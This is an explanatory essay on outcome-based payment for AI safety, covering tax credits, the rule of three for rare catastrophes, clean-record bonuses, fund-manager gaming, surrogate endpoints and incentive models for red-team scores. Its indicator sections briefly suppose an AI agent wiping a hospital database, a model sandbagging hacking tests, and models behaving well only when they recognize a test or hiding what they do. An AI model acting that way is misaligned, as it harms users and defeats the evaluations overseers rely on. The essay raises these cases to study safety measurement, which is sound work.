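# Paying for AI safety by results when catastrophes are too rare to count

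## What it means to pay for AI safety by results

Outcome-based payment for AI safety means paying a company that develops AI systems an amount that depends on a measured safety result. The payer can be a government, an insurer or a charitable funder, and the payment can be a subsidy, a tax credit, a prize or a discount on an insurance premium. A fee that rises as safety gets worse creates the same incentive. In the more familiar arrangement, the payer rewards effort by refunding a share of what the company shows it spent on safety research.

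The most important result in AI safety is that no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe is harm too large for any company to pay for, and the examples usually cited are systemic failures, malicious use of a powerful model and loss of human control over one. Such events are too rare to count, and a payer who relies on them to distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones will find out only after the damage is done. Payment therefore has to depend on something the payer can observe now.

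### Why developers may spend too little

A developer collects most of the profit from a more capable model but bears only part of the harm if the model does damage. Courts can take only what a company owns, so a company is judgment-proof when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. If $50 billion of damages would bankrupt it, the prospect of $5 trillion deters it no further. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, reports that AI labs put tens to hundreds of dollars into capability for every dollar they put into safety. The article attributes the gap to this split between private rewards and shared risks.

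Safety research can also benefit the public without benefiting the company that paid for it. Haykel calls this a positive externality in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The usual example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. According to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the team ended up with 1% to 2%, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year.

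One company's record is thin evidence about an industry, but a theoretical model supports the same conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

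A payment can make safety work worthwhile for a developer. Suppose a piece of safety work costs $1 million, is worth $3 million to the public, and brings the developer $800,000 in avoided lawsuits and customer trust. The developer will skip it. If somebody refunds a quarter of the cost, the developer pays only $750,000, which is less than the $800,000 it gains, so it has a reason to do the work.

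Giving money to firms racing to build AGI also has side effects. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and whether they also make it more dangerous depends on how many firms are racing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful.

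### Paying for spending

A payment basis is the quantity used to calculate a payment. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo for Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses research spending as the basis. It proposes a 25% tax credit for investments in AI security research and responsible development. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish the findings (with redactions where security requires them) and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would lapse after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* reported in March 2025 that ARI would press Republicans to include the credit in their budget package.

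Haykel gives an example in which a developer with $40 million of qualifying investments earns a credit of $10 million. He also describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the company only $2.1 million at the 21% US corporate rate, so a drafter would have to decide which he means. A bigger problem is that the example applies the 25% rate to the whole sum rather than to the increase in spending. If a hypothetical developer, Tarn, spent $39 million last year and $40 million this year, the Treasury would give up $10 million in return for $1 million of additional research. If Tarn had spent $40 million in both years, it would receive nothing.

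A second drawback of a baseline that moves with past spending is that every extra dollar spent this year raises next year's baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) explains that the more popular version of the US general research credit has a headline rate of 14% but an effective rate of about 8%, because research done today reduces the credits of the following three years. It concludes that the attempt to reward only additional research has not worked, and that a flat credit would target new research just as well.

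Another problem is that much of what counts is ordinary business. ARI lists eight areas: governance, security, safety, fairness, alignment (getting systems to act on human values), transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Tarn could count the privacy work that its customers' contracts already require, its defences against account theft, or the design research behind its chat window. The duty to publish gives outsiders something to inspect, and Haykel relies on it for that purpose. But although a published paper is evidence that research took place, it is poor evidence of what the research cost or whether it made anyone safer.

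China's InnoCom programme gives an idea of how much relabelling a payer should expect. It cut the corporate tax rate to 15% for firms whose reported research spending passed a set share of revenue. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 24.2% of the reported research spending was relabelled from other expenses. The evidence is a sharp drop in other administrative expenses right at the threshold, which any single audit might well miss. ARI's previous-year rule, if it works as in the example, creates the same kind of threshold. The paper also concludes that where relabelling is common, a threshold can work better than a flat credit, because inspectors have fewer firms to watch. There are few frontier AI developers to begin with.

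Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme with three parts. The first is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the US credit for developing drugs against rare diseases. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, says it would cover staff training in secure design, alignment research, tests of resistance to attack, and work on making a model's decisions intelligible. Training looks the easiest to relabel, since a company can describe almost any engineering course as secure design. The second part pays buyers of AI products that meet a safety standard; Arbel imagines a 10% credit on the use of a certified model. The third takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers, which in the draft meant those whose systems had caused significant safety failures. The buyers' credit and the clawback do depend on results, but certification shows only that a model met the standard, and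 a clawback triggered by a failure would come too late if that failure were a catastrophe.

Arbel concedes that safety work is hard to distinguish from general capability work and calls this the most serious objection to the research credit. He answers that labs already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy. This addresses diversion of the subsidy, but not the relabeling of other spending as safety, which takes no elaborate scheme. Tarn would only need an accountant to book its privacy team under safety.

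Even so, paying on spending has advantages. Auditors know how to read payrolls, invoices and contracts, and nobody has to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The money also supports experiments that fail, which make up much of good research. Companies do respond to such incentives, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that the existing credit raises research investment by 8.6% to 34.3%, depending on how sensitive firms are to cost. The draft that Narotzki reviewed argues that waiting for perfect measures of safety would favour capability, and that it is better to start with broad, verifiable categories and refine them. But auditors can mainly verify the amount spent. It is harder to judge whether the work was serious, and Narotzki reports that tax officials may lack the expertise to do so.

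Whether more spending by a developer produces more safety also depends on who else is spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that licenses a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. The businesses, not the developer, pay when the chatbot misbehaves. Each business's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost without any penalty from imperfect safety training, b scales that penalty, and β is how quickly more data reduces it. A business can add data for its own use. The developer can add data that helps all the businesses and recover part of the gain through the access fees it negotiates. Because it recovers only part, the developer may invest less than the amount that would maximize the industry's total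 profit. Competition generally pushes the businesses to invest more than that amount.

Tsoy then compares remedies. Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety, and fines for accidents, raise investment without public money, but they cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at public expense, but their effect on safety depends on who receives them. As long as the businesses do some safety work of their own, they cut it back when the developer does more, and the total stays the same. In that case, subsidizing the developer increases its spending without making the finished product safer, while subsidizing the businesses does make it safer. A payer who looked only at the developer's spending would wrongly conclude that the developer's subsidy had worked.

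Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, which is a large omission for the present question. It covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic text and unqualified advice, which decline smoothly as training data grows and which hurt the businesses through lost reputation or penalties. Catastrophes are too rare to cause such regular losses. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which requires a regulator who can already measure safety well enough to punish any shortfall.

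### Paying for results

The first direct comparison of the two approaches comes from wind power. From 2009 to 2012, US wind-farm developers could choose between a tax credit of about $23 for every megawatt-hour they generated over ten years and a cash grant of 30% of what the farm cost to build. Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney (2023), in *Investment versus Output Subsidies*, found that farms on the grant produced 10% to 12% less power than they would have under the credit. Owners paid by the megawatt-hour have more reason to keep their turbines repaired. Weaker farms might also have preferred the grant, so one of the paper's tests used only farms that opened within a year of the policy change, whose owners had chosen sites and turbines before anyone knew a grant was coming. Aldy and colleagues estimate that paying for output would have bought the same power for 29% less public money.

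A wind farm's output can be metered, but AI safety has no comparable measure so far. Even for wind farms, between a third and two-thirds of the extra metered output may have come from outbidding other generators when demand was low, rather than from better upkeep. Aldy and colleagues still favour paying for output, but the example shows that the measure that payment is based on can rise for reasons other than the one the payer had in mind.

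As far as the public record shows, no government pays AI developers according to measured safety results. The Congressional Research Service listed four federal research credits in February 2026, and none is for AI safety. An AI tax credit described in Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) would reward training workers. In April 2026, Arbel was still presenting the safety credit as an idea for policymakers to take up.

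The nearest existing scheme is in China and pays AI developers' customers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area refunds local organisations up to half of what they spend on AI models, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, according to its guide to "model vouchers", *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*. The model must be on file with the national internet regulator. Shenzhen offers up to 2 million yuan on a similar condition, according to The Star's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (2024). ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes several rounds of registration in which officials test the model directly, so the public money depends on passing a test. But a developer gains nothing by passing comfortably instead of barely. The safety standard that supports the testing, in a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET,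 is also primarily for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

Some proposals go further, such as the milestone prizes proposed by the German economic institute ZEW. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, favours prizes in general but doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail to write a technical prize for it.

Without a full solution, a payer needs an indicator, or proxy, which is something observable that stands in for the risk of catastrophe. A leading indicator is meant to change before harm occurs, unlike a count of past harms. Suppose the Treasury sets aside $50 million a year for Tarn and wants to tie the money to an indicator. It can choose from four kinds.

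- **Near-miss counts.** The Treasury could count events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a Tarn agent that starts to wipe a hospital's database before an engineer stops it.
- **Red-team findings.** It could have people or programs deliberately try to make Tarn's model misbehave, and pay more the less often they succeed.
- **Security tests.** It could authorise a team to break into Tarn's own systems and see whether the team can steal the model or tamper with it.
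- **Capability assessments.** It could test whether the model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, if it tried or if someone asked.

A payer can also try to put a price on the risk itself, through near-miss damages, expert surveys or catastrophe bonds.

Counts of events need to be divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity over which someone counts them, such as queries answered or hours of agent work. If Tarn has 10 near misses in a year with one billion queries and 12 in a year with two billion, the count rises by a fifth but the rate falls from 10 per billion to 6.

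Gaming means improving the indicator without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. Tarn could discourage its staff from writing up near misses, or train its model on the red team's own prompts. It could secure only the server it expects the testers to attack, or train the model to do badly at hacking whenever it is being tested. Both a relabelled salary and a gamed indicator waste the Treasury's money, but a gamed indicator also leaves the Treasury believing that the risk has gone down.

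## What a record without a catastrophe can and cannot show

The Treasury could pay Tarn for every year in which it causes no catastrophe, but even a dangerous developer will usually get through a year without causing one, so Tarn could be paid whether or not it was safe. The rule would still be simpler than using any of these indicators. It would also tie payment to the outcome that matters and leave little to argue about at the end of the year.

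### The rule of three

Suppose a developer has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe each year, regardless of what happened in other years. The chance of T years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^T. Statisticians usually count a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, so the largest p for which this record would not be surprising satisfies (1 − p)^T = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives T × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so pT is about 3 and p is about 3/T.

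By the rule of three, after T years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a record with no events would occur less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

Bringing the upper bound on annual risk down to 1% takes 300 years without a catastrophe. Five developers pooling their records would need 60 years. If each has gone four years without a catastrophe, they have 20 developer-years between them, which rules out only risks above about 15% a year.

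Even 60 years overstates the evidence, because adding the years together assumes that the risk stays the same. Developers replace their models often, and a newer model may be able to do more damage than the ones that produced the clean record. If the count restarted with each new model and a model lasted six months, five developers would never have more than 2.5 clean developer-years. The exact formula then rules out only risks above 70% a year.

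Pooling also assumes that developers fail independently. AI developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, so a flaw in one company's model may well be present in the others. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. In the extreme case where all five AI developers would fail together, 60 calendar years count as only 60 developer-years, and the upper bound is 5% rather than 1%.

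The same assumption can mislead a developer that stacks several safeguards and multiplies their failure rates together. Butler and Finelli imagine a system with three versions of a program, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours. The system fails only if two versions fail at once. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. But if the versions share a weakness that makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they still assumed independence, they would believe the system is about 300 times as reliable as it is.

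### What a clean decade reveals

The Treasury may not need to know Tarn's exact risk. It may only want to know whether Tarn is one of the safer developers. Here is how often developers with different levels of risk would get through ten years without a catastrophe:

| Yearly risk | Chance of a clean decade |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 90.4% |
| 2% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% |

A developer with a 1% annual risk is only about 1.1 times as likely to have a clean decade as one with a 2% annual risk (0.904 divided by 0.817). If the Treasury started out thinking Tarn equally likely to be either kind, ten clean years would raise its confidence that Tarn is the safer kind from 50% to 52.5%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the safer kind would take about 295 clean years. Even a developer with a 10% annual risk, which almost anyone would call reckless, has a clean decade about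 one time in three.

### Lessons from cars and aircraft

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked through the same problem for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that they are no worse. It would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

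That calculation assumes perfect driving. If the cars do sometimes kill people but are 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving it. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. These figures are more comparable to outcome-based payment, because a payer wants to reward improvement. By the same formula, proving that a developer had cut its risk from 2% to 1% would take at least 620 developer-years, and the improved developer would cause about six catastrophes in that time.

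Rates of common events are much easier to test. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so one month without a reported crash could be enough to show that the same 100 cars match the human rate.

One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they consider only the miles a car has driven. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, argues that no company would develop a self-driving car without taking many precautions first, and that the driving should add to whatever confidence those precautions justify. The point is fair, and it applies to AI developers too. But the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence before it.

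*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quantifies that dependence. In one example, an observer watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must already have given it a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points. An observer who starts with no particular opinion should, after any period without failure, expect only an even chance of another such period of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini call this starting point rather unrealistic, but a payer who knew nothing about Tarn except its ten clean years would be in roughly that position.

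Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy of the program until it failed would take over a million years, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. They allow that testing can go faster than real life, and become practical, for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. A program that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.32 years of testing.

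AI developers have some of this advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model on simulated tasks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their own work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy and can detect wrong answers. An AI developer would also have to extrapolate from simulated tasks to rare failures in the real world.

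The systems may still be safe. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe even though it depends on requirements of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini explain that aviation authorities certify software on its design practices and documentation instead of asking for a proven failure rate. Tarn might likewise be very safe long before its record could prove it. But the Treasury would be paying on that record, which would look much the same if Tarn were unsafe.

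### The price of a clean-record bonus

A payment can work even when the payer learns little from it. If Tarn would lose its bonus after a catastrophe, it has a reason to be careful even if nobody can measure how careful it is. How well the payment works depends on how strong that reason is.

Suppose the bonus is $100 million for each year without a catastrophe. At a 2% risk, Tarn can expect $98 million a year. If it cuts the risk to 1%, it can expect $99 million. Halving the risk therefore earns it an extra $1 million a year, and Tarn will do the work only if it costs less than that (leaving aside its other reasons to avoid a catastrophe). The Treasury would have paid the other $98 million anyway, on average.

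If a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, lowering its yearly probability by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to the public, or 50,000 times what Tarn gains. In general, a bonus of B rewards a reduction of Δp in the risk with B × Δp, while the public gains H × Δp, where H is the harm. These are equal only when B = H, so a correct incentive needs a bonus as large as the harm, minus any part of the harm the developer would have to pay for. Here the public would have to offer Tarn trillions of dollars a year and would pay it in almost every year.

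The Treasury could get more for its money by permanently ending the bonus after a catastrophe. Tarn would then risk losing all its future payments, worth about $1.5 billion at 5% interest if its risk in later years stays at 2%. Cutting this year's risk by one percentage point would be worth $15 million to Tarn instead of $1 million, but that is still only 0.03% of $50 billion.

### Fund managers who hide rare losses

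Investors have a similar problem when they pay fund managers for good returns. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager called Oz who has no skill and $100 million of other people's money. Oz sells contracts that oblige the fund to pay $1 million each if an event with a 10% chance occurs within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He charges the fair price of $100,000 per contract and puts the proceeds and the original $100 million into government bills paying 4%, which is enough to cover 111 contracts.

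In nine years out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund grows by about 15.5%. When it does happen, the buyers take nearly everything. Oz charges the usual fees of 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above 4%. Over five years, he can expect to earn more than $19 million, and there is a 59% chance that the fund closes without anyone discovering what he was doing.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any series of superior returns by selling contracts that usually cost nothing and occasionally wipe out the fund. For example, a manager with no skill can beat the market by 3% a year for ten years with a probability of 1/1.03^10, or 74%. He can therefore expect at least 74% of the fees of a skilled manager who does so reliably. In the published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), they conclude that no payment scheme can separate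 skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns. Postponing bonuses or clawing them back does not solve the problem unless investors can also see what the managers hold.

An AI developer that skips safety work makes essentially the same trade as Oz: it saves money every year but adds a small chance of disaster. The trade may even be easier for the developer, because Oz has to produce returns that look exceptional, while a developer paid for a clean record only has to get through the year without a catastrophe. A reckless developer may also sincerely believe that it is safe, just as Foster and Young's unskilled managers may believe in their own talent.

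Their argument against penalties applies less well to AI safety. Foster and Young suppose that managers must put up a deposit and lose it if the fund does badly. A skilled manager gives up the high returns she could have earned by investing that money herself. As a result, any deposit large enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings also keeps out skilled ones. But skill at AI safety does not help a company earn more on its cash. A deposit would cost a safe developer about as much to put up as an unsafe one, and the unsafe one would lose it more often. With a $10 billion deposit, cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would be worth $100 million a year to Tarn. In principle, a deposit could attract safe developers and deter unsafe ones, although it would again have to be as large as the harm to give the full incentive.

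Makarov and Plantin, in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015), propose long-term contracts for fund managers in which the payment dates depend on the manager's performance so far. This helps if hidden losses tend to appear before the contract ends. A catastrophe with a 1% yearly risk takes 100 years to arrive on average, and few contracts with an AI developer would last that long.

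### Why penalties after the event do not solve the problem

If a bonus would have to be enormous, a government might prefer to let the developer operate and make it pay for any catastrophe it causes. The public then spends nothing in a year without a catastrophe. A penalty is also a much stronger incentive than the $100 million bonus. If Tarn owns $50 billion and would lose all of it in a catastrophe, cutting its yearly risk from 2% to 1% is worth $500 million a year.

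That is still only a hundredth of the $50 billion the cut is worth to the public, because Tarn can lose only what it owns. Tarn also gains nothing from making a catastrophe smaller unless the damage falls below $50 billion. A shutdown system that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $500 billion would save the public $4.5 trillion but save Tarn nothing, since it would be bankrupt either way. Clawing back old bonuses has the same limit, because Tarn can return only money it still has. Some proposals would instead charge developers for near misses, while they can still pay.

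*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they could not pay for the damage. Trout also mentions that, in theory, a company close to bankruptcy may spend more on prevention, because the money would go to its victims anyway if an accident happened. But this effect matters less when an accident is less likely, so it offers little help with catastrophes.

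Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion in damages, but that AI start-ups probably could not. He takes $20 billion to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. His figures are from 2025, and the leading start-ups have become much larger since then. Even the largest companies in his comparison had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, well short of $5 trillion.

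Trout's preferred remedy is to require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Developers would then pay for part of the risk each year through their premiums, instead of all at once after a catastrophe. But a $5 trillion loss is more than four times the roughly $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the combined spare capital of US property and casualty insurers, so insurance could cover only part of it. Premiums would also encourage care only if the insurer could see how careful the developer was, and the insurer could learn no more about that from a clean record than the Treasury can.

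## How to test an indicator before tying money to it

A clean record is weak evidence of safety, so suppose the Treasury hires a red team. In the first year the team gets Tarn's model to misbehave in 40 of 1,000 attempts. The Treasury then offers Tarn a bonus for improvement, and the next year the team succeeds only 20 times. Tarn may have made the model safer, but it could have got the same score by training the model on last year's prompts or by fixing faults that could never have led to a catastrophe.

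Before offering the bonus, the Treasury should have asked five questions about the score. They apply to any other indicator as well:

1. Does the indicator predict the harm?
2. Does improving the indicator reduce the harm?
3. How noisy is it?
4. Can an outsider verify it?
5. How much does it cost to fake a good result, compared with earning one?

An indicator is worth paying for only if it predicts harm and improving it would reduce that harm. Umbrella use predicts rain, for example, but paying people to leave their umbrellas at home would not make rain less likely.

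Noise is the easiest of the five to calculate. If Tarn's model really fails 4% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts will usually produce between 28 and 52 failures. A fall from 40 to 20 is probably more than luck, but a fall to 35 could easily be luck. If Tarn may take the test five times and submit its best result, it can expect about 33 failures without changing the model. The noise is larger if the attempts are not independent. For example, the thousand prompts might be 20 tricks with 50 variants each, so a single trick that starts or stops working could move the count by as many as 50.

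Whether the Treasury can verify an indicator depends on who holds the evidence. The Treasury can rerun a red-team test on the model that Tarn's customers use, but it can't rerun a near miss inside the company, and the only record of one may be in Tarn's own logs.

Suppose Tarn could halve its score honestly for $20 million, or fake the improvement for $1 million by training on the old prompts. If the bonus were $5 million, only faking would be profitable. If it were $30 million, honest work would be profitable too, but Tarn would still make more by faking. If the Treasury had an even chance of catching Tarn and could fine it $50 million, faking would cost $26 million on average, which is more than the honest work.

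### Drugs that improved the measurement and harmed the patient

Medical researchers have long experience testing whether improving an indicator reduces the harm. A trial that measures deaths needs many patients and many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumor size.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether those drugs also saved lives. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the improvement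 doctors were looking for.

After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeat, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

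The extra beats did predict death, so they would have passed the first question on the list. They failed the second. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, published a few months before the trial's first results, had set out what a surrogate would need in order to pass. Let λ be the death rate at time t, S the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. Prentice's main condition is

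λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S).

In words, the surrogate must capture everything the treatment does to the death rate, so that once we know how the surrogate has behaved, knowing which treatment the patient received does not change our estimate of that rate. Prentice adds that the surrogate must carry some information about the death rate, and that the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out on average. The two heart drugs violated the main condition. They reduced extra heartbeats but raised the death rate, so they must have had some effect that the count of extra beats did not capture.

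For AI safety, the condition means that two developers with the same score must be equally dangerous, however they obtained it. A red-team score might meet this condition as long as developers can improve it only by making their models more robust. It stops meeting the condition when a developer learns to train on the test prompts.

Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a fair way to compare two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking habits can show which anti-smoking course will prevent more lung cancer, but they are no use for judging a pill meant to prevent it. A payer therefore has to list the ways a developer might improve the score and check whether the indicator is valid for each one, rather than certify it once and for all.

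The most dangerous effects to overlook are those that change the outcome without changing the indicator. Torcetrapib, a drug for people at high risk of heart disease, raised HDL or "good" cholesterol by 72.1% and lowered LDL or "bad" cholesterol by 24.9% within a year, according to *Effects of torcetrapib in patients at high risk for coronary events*. But patients who took it alongside a standard drug had 25% more major cardiovascular events than patients on the standard drug alone, and their death rate was 58% higher. Torcetrapib also raised their blood pressure and disturbed the salts in their blood. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of drug development, attributes the deaths to these side effects, although the trial could not rule out that the drug's way of raising HDL was itself harmful. An AI developer could get a similar result by training its model to refuse more requests, if the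 training also made the model better at hiding what it was doing.

Few indicators in medicine fully meet Prentice's condition. A guideline for planning trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. No AI indicator is likely to meet them either. It is more useful for a payer to ask how badly an indicator falls short, because that determines how much money can safely be tied to it.

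### How strongly to pay on an imperfect indicator

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, explains why an indicator with an excellent record may fail as soon as someone ties payment to it, because the record comes from a time when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. The law does not show how much damage to expect or whether a small payment would still be worthwhile, so we need a model to answer those questions.

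Suppose Tarn can do h units of hardening, which makes the model safer, and f units of test-fitting, which improves the model only on the red team's own cases. Each kind of work gets harder as Tarn does more of it, so the total cost is ½h² + ½f². A unit of hardening is worth 1 to the public and a unit of test-fitting is worth nothing. The safety score, where higher is better, is h + 2f, so a unit of test-fitting raises it twice as much as a unit of hardening.

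If the Treasury pays b for each point, Tarn chooses h and f to maximize

b(h + 2f) − ½h² − ½f².

Tarn keeps hardening until the next unit would cost more than the b it earns, which happens at h = b. Test-fitting earns 2b per unit, so f = 2b. The public's benefit minus the cost of Tarn's work is then b − ½(b² + 4b²), or b − 2.5b². The payment only moves money from the Treasury to Tarn, so it cancels out. If the Treasury could pay for hardening directly, Tarn would do one unit of it and no test-fitting, for a net gain of 0.5.

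| Payment per point (b) | Real hardening | Test-fitting | Score | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The best payment, 0.2 per point, captures only 20% of the attainable gain. Above 0.4, the scheme is worse than paying nothing. At full strength, which would be correct if the score measured only hardening, society loses 1.5. The Treasury couldn't see any of this from the score, which keeps rising down the table. It also couldn't use the score to recognize a good developer, because Tarn scores 1 when the payment is 0.2, and so would an ideal developer that did five times as much hardening and no test-fitting.

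The best rate is even lower if the Treasury wants the public to gain something after paying the bonus. At 0.2 per point, the bonus is 0.2, which equals the value of the hardening it pays for, and Tarn keeps the whole net gain as profit. The public does best at 0.1 per point, where it gains 0.05 after the bonus.

More generally, if test-fitting moves the score k times as much as hardening does, the best payment per point is 1/(1 + k²), and the share of the gain it captures is also 1/(1 + k²). If a test with unfamiliar cases reduced k from 2 to ½, that share would rise from 20% to 80%. In this model, improving the test does far more good than increasing the bonus.

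The example assumes that test-fitting is wasteful but harmless. If each unit of test-fitting also did half a unit of harm, for instance by teaching the model to behave well only when it recognizes a test, the harm would exactly cancel the benefit from hardening, and any payment would lose money. A payer who suspects this sort of harm can't assume that a small bonus is safe.

The principle behind the example comes from George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), which showed that a performance measure should respond to a worker's actions in the same way as the employer's real objective does. A past correlation between the two does not establish this, because both may respond to things the worker does not control. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) expressed the mismatch between measure and objective as an angle. In the example,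 the public's interests point in the direction (1, 0) and the score in the direction (1, 2). The angle between them is about 63 degrees, and the square of its cosine is the example's 20%.

A second indicator can correct part of the mismatch. According to Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, from *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), a payment should use any measure that adds information about the worker's effort beyond what existing measures provide. One such measure is how other developers score. If somebody publishes a new attack that defeats every model, Tarn's score will fall through no fault of Tarn's, and the payer will be able to tell because its rivals' scores will fall too.

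Another application is a hidden test, whose cases Tarn has not seen. Suppose the hidden score is h + f, because the hidden cases somewhat resemble the public ones. The Treasury could pay 2 for each point on the hidden test and deduct 1 for each point on the public test. Since 2(h + f) − (h + 2f) = h, Tarn would earn money only from hardening. In practice the Treasury would not know the weights so precisely, and Tarn could collect more by deliberately doing badly on the public test. But the gap between the two scores is useful even if no money depends on it, because a developer whose public score rises much faster than its hidden score is probably fitting the test.

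So far, hardening and test-fitting have not competed for the same staff. Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered workers whose duties compete for their time when the employer can measure only some of those duties. Their familiar example is a teacher who is paid by test scores and so spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Suppose Tarn has 40 safety engineers. Twenty work on defenses that the red team tests, and 20 monitor the agents Tarn uses internally, which is work no test covers. A bonus for the red-team score might move ten engineers from monitoring to defenses. The defenses would improve without any cheating, but the public might lose more from the weaker monitoring than it gained.

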